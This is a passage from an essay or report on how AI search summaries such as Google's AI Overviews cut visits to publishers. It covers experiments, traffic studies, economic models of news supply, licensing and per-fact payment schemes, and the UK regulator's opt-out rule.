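People could also add their own filter on top of the platform's. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people fewer hostile political posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers didn't need X's permission. The extension could reorder the feed because a browser receives the posts individually. An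 AI assistant sends a finished answer, and no extension can restore the sources the assistant left out, so a user-chosen filter for AI search would need access to the underlying results.

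## Who pays for the original information that AI systems summarise

An AI answer depends on pages that somebody had to write. Many websites fund that work with the advertising money and new subscribers that visits bring in. A reader who is satisfied with the answer has little reason to visit.

### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to measure how many visits publishers lose to AI Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who mainly used Google and Chrome. Each installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for a random 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The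 other 295 people got AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.

Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The table covers only those searches.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On searches that trigger them, Overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38% and raised the number of searches without a click by 33%. On the remaining searches, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups clicked about equally often. They also made about the same number of searches, so extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. In 1,000 searches, about 420 show an Overview and lose an average of 0.23 clicks each, so other websites lose about 97 of 620 visits, or 16%.

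Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites only when they appeared at the top of the page, as more than 80% did. In those searches, the first ordinary result lost about half its clicks. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen estimated the overall loss of clicks at 39.8% and said that links inside Overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks. People who clicked stayed no longer than they did without Overviews, although Google has said that Overviews send websites better visitors.

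The people without Overviews said they were as satisfied with their searches as everyone else and found information as easily. This is weak evidence that Overviews are useless to readers, because someone who saves a minute now and then may not remember it two weeks later, and the survey didn't test whether people had found the right answer.

AI Mode probably takes more visits. People who used it clicked 0.36 times per search, against 0.52 for ordinary Google users, but many others left the study or bypassed the extension, so the comparison isn't a fair test. Chatbots also send few visitors to other sites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that people went on to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

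### Wikipedia's losses and Reddit's gains

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google gave AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024, before it introduced them in most other countries. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

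The experiment is stronger evidence because it randomised who saw Overviews. The Wikipedia study depends on the assumption that, without Overviews, English traffic would have moved in step with German and French traffic. Anything else that changed American reading habits in 2024, such as faster adoption of ChatGPT, would look like an effect of Overviews. The estimate also varies with the comparison language. It is 16.5% against Japanese. The paper's February version, which counted all page views and compared English with four other languages, gave an estimate of about 15%.

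The two studies' results may still be consistent. If only a third of English Wikipedia's search visitors could see Overviews, a 5% fall overall would mean a 15% fall among them. The Wikipedia data also cover many months of real traffic, while the experiment covers two weeks on desktop computers.

Reddit, a site of discussion forums, seems to have gained from Google's AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit's adult communities, which Overviews are not allowed to cite, with its other communities. After Overviews spread to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, with the largest relative gains in small and mid-sized communities. The effect was 2.3 times as large in communities where people share opinions and experiences as in those where they exchange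 facts. One possible reason is that a summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, while someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion.

Comments don't measure visits, and anything else that favoured general communities over adult ones would have had the same effect. The extra gain for discussions of experience also largely disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google.

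### Fewer visits and cheaper falsehoods

Economists have modelled how websites respond to losing visits, because the response is harder to observe. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, treat true news as a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it reaches many people who never visited the newspaper that reported it. In their model, producers earn money only from visits, false stories cost less to produce than true ones, and some readers can't tell the two apart.

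A true story attracts every reader, while a false one attracts only those who can't tell it is false. If all readers value news equally, publishing a false story is profitable when the ratio of its cost to a true story's is below the share of readers who can't tell. If 30% of readers can't tell, for example, producers publish only true stories as long as a false one costs more than 30% as much. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this the truthful equilibrium. Below that cost, the market moves to a truth-lies equilibrium, in which producers publish both. They still publish some true stories because informed readers spend more time on each one as true stories become scarce.

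The paper's formulas give the results below, using the values behind its diagrams and holding readers' interest and the cost of true stories constant.

| Cost of a false story, relative to a true one | False share of new stories | Output of true stories | Output of true stories with 16% fewer visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 100 | 84 |
| 25% | 40% | 87 | 73 |
| 20% | 66% | 74 | 62 |
| 10% | 93% | 50 | 42 |

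Fewer visits reduce the output of true and false stories by the same proportion, so the mix stays the same. When false stories become cheaper to produce, they make up a larger share of the total and also take readers' time away from true stories. Together, these changes reduce both the number of true stories and their share.

The long-run loss can be much larger, because reporters build on earlier reporting, and finding out more about a subject costs more when little is known about it. In the paper's diagrams, which assume that all news is true, AI systems and platforms at first take 20% of readers' time. Raising that share to 40% lowers the stock of information by about a fifth. By my calculation from the same functions, the stock falls by more than 40% at a share of 50%, and to zero just above that. Nobody has estimated these functions from data, so the 50% only illustrates how suddenly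 a collapse could come.

AI also helps information reach people, which the model takes into account. Readers may be better informed at first because they can use more of what exists, but worse informed later if producers then find out less. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet can't say which effect is larger. They point out that AI's mistakes protect publishers for now, because readers who don't trust an answer check the source.

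Wei Li, an economist who discussed the paper at its presentation, asks in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”* (2025) for a threshold at which the readers AI takes away outnumber those it brings. Li also notes that without even rough estimates, nobody can tell how large the effects are. The model may fit news better than science, where grants, patents and licences pay for much of the work. It also omits reputation, as Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge, and the subscribers *Süddeutsche Zeitung* kept after its quiz suggest that reputation matters. Krasowski's *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (2026) presents another model, which includes the savings AI brings to people who make content. These savings counteract the loss of visits.

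### When content no longer pays for its replacement

Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, shows that the open web can decline even if all content is true, all AI answers are accurate and users are rational. If the AI platform doesn't take full account of what it will need later, it sends too few visitors to its sources, and information that is expensive to produce no longer earns enough to fund its replacement.

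Suppose the income from 100 articles pays for 105 new ones by the time the old ones are out of date. If visits fall by 16%, and income falls with them, that income pays for only 88 new articles, and the income from those 88 pays for 78. The number of articles keeps falling even though their quality stays the same.

Lost visits also remove information about quality. A visitor who returns to the search results after three seconds and tries the next one can give the search engine evidence about the first page. When people read only the AI's answer, the search engine gets much less evidence about which sources are good. Ordinary search gets worse, so more people rely on AI answers, which removes still more of this evidence.

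A single dominant AI company would have some reason to keep its sources in business, because it would later bear the loss if they closed. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that competing companies might not, since each could leave the others to pay. Competition among AI assistants may therefore protect users from biased answers without helping the people who supply the facts.

### Licences, crawling charges and payment per fact

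AI companies can pay sources directly through licences. The two sides negotiate the price, which favours publishers whose content an AI company would find hard to do without. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to get agreements and small ones to lack the bargaining power to get them. They add that a licence can replace advertising income but not the readers who would have become subscribers. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* compares conditions in this market to those that damaged journalism earlier.

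Cloudflare and Amazon let websites charge AI crawlers for access at a price the publisher sets. But an AI system may use a page in a million answers after crawling it once, and the publisher can't easily know which pages will be used that way. Publishers can instead refuse access, but *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites evidence that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost traffic compared with those that didn't.

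Repetition is an even bigger obstacle to a good price. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) split news articles about the war between Iran and the United States into single facts and comments, then had an AI system use these to answer 1,974 real search queries. On average, 22.4 publishers carried each news fact that the answers used. An AI company needs only one of those publishers, so each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price can fall close to zero however much the original report cost.

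Mobius and colleagues, many of whom work at Microsoft, propose that publishers be paid for each fact an AI uses, whichever publisher's page the AI read. They compare three ways of dividing the money. Suppose an answer earns publishers $1 and uses two facts. A national newspaper found the first, and nine other sites repeated it. Only a local paper has the second.

| Rule | National newspaper | Each of the nine sites | Local paper |
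|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone who carried the fact | 5 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| Everything to whoever published it first | 50 cents | nothing | 50 cents |
| Payment for being indispensable to the answer | 0.9 cents | 0.9 cents | 91 cents |

The local paper does well under every rule because no other outlet has the fact it reported. Small publishers in general do less well. Established outlets that do their own reporting made up 10% of publishers in the data, but they received 42% of the money under equal shares and 46–50% when it went to whoever published first. Paying the first publisher rewards original reporting, but it also concentrated payments on a few large outlets.

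It depends on accurate publication times, which many pages lack. It also doesn't check whether a fact is true, and somebody who invents a story is always the first to publish it. Mobius and colleagues reply that fabricated news is a tiny fraction of what people read, but the studies they cite date from 2019 and 2020, before generative AI made fabrication so easy.

The rules also only divide the money, and so far the AI company has most of the say in how much there is to divide. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to the value their content delivers, with the Associated Press and Condé Nast among the first partners, but the announcement did not explain how Microsoft would calculate that value. There is little public evidence of how much any of these schemes has paid.

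Chan proposes a royalty to compensate websites for lost visitors. In the experiment, each Overview reduced visits to websites by 0.23. In the Wikipedia study, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that 1,000 page views earn a site between $9 and $31 from advertising. Together, these figures suggest a royalty of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 cents for each search with an Overview. A platform could keep the figure up to date by hiding Overviews on a small random share of searches, as the extension did.

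Payments of that size look affordable. Over two weeks, a typical participant saw about 41 Overviews and made about nine fewer visits. If each visit would have taken a minute, the time saved is worth more than $2 at $15 an hour, while the websites lost between 8 and 29 cents in advertising. Payments would have to be larger to cover lost subscriptions. Chan would also pay extra for topics that much else depends on and have auditors check where information came from, because money alone doesn't replace the lost evidence about quality.

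### The right to opt out

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has dealt with publishers' consent before dealing with payment. Its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. The *Publisher CR final decision* covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's wider AI services. A publisher that opts out keeps its place in ordinary search. Google must also credit sources clearly and, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*, give publishers data on how users engage with their material in AI answers.

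Google has until about March 2027, nine months, to comply. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it could let publishers opt out page by page but would need nine months to do so. Google was already testing a control with some British sites in June and plans to extend it to other countries.

The CMA expects the rule to strengthen publishers' bargaining position with Google. That should hold for a publisher with information no one else has. But if ten sites answer the same question and one opts out, Google can write the Overview from the other nine. The site that left still loses the visits, and it loses its link in the answer too. If all ten left, Google would have to pay somebody or show no Overview, but each site does better by staying while the others leave. The News Media Association, which represents British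 publishers, called the rule a significant step but said that fair payment would still need political support, according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*.

Publishers have also complained to the EU's competition authorities. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025, partly because Google gave publishers no way to keep their content out of them. It is also examining how Google uses YouTube creators' videos to train AI. According to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, the case was still open in June, and Google's new control might help the company in it.

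### What the lost pages were worth

Readers may lose little if some of the pages that are losing visits disappear. Many exist to catch people searching for a simple fact, and they repeat what hundreds of other pages already contain. If 15 of the 22 publishers that carry a fact stopped repeating it, readers would lose almost nothing, provided the publisher that found it carried on. People were equally satisfied with and without Overviews, which fits this view, since they apparently missed neither the summaries nor the extra pages.

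Shi and colleagues found that websites funded by advertising get a smaller share of the visits sent by ChatGPT than of those sent by Google, while reference and technical sites get a larger share. Advertising pays for newspapers as well as clickbait, so this shift could hurt both. Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, has also lost visits, and this may eventually leave fewer people to write and correct its articles.

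Fewer visits could remove original reporting and leave the pages that copy it. Suppose a site spends $5 on rewriting a popular answer and earns $6 from visits, while a newspaper spends $5,000 on an investigation and earns $6,000. Visits then fall by 30%, and AI cuts the cost of the rewrite to 50 cents and the cost of the investigation to $4,500. The rewrite still makes $3.70, but the investigation now loses $300.
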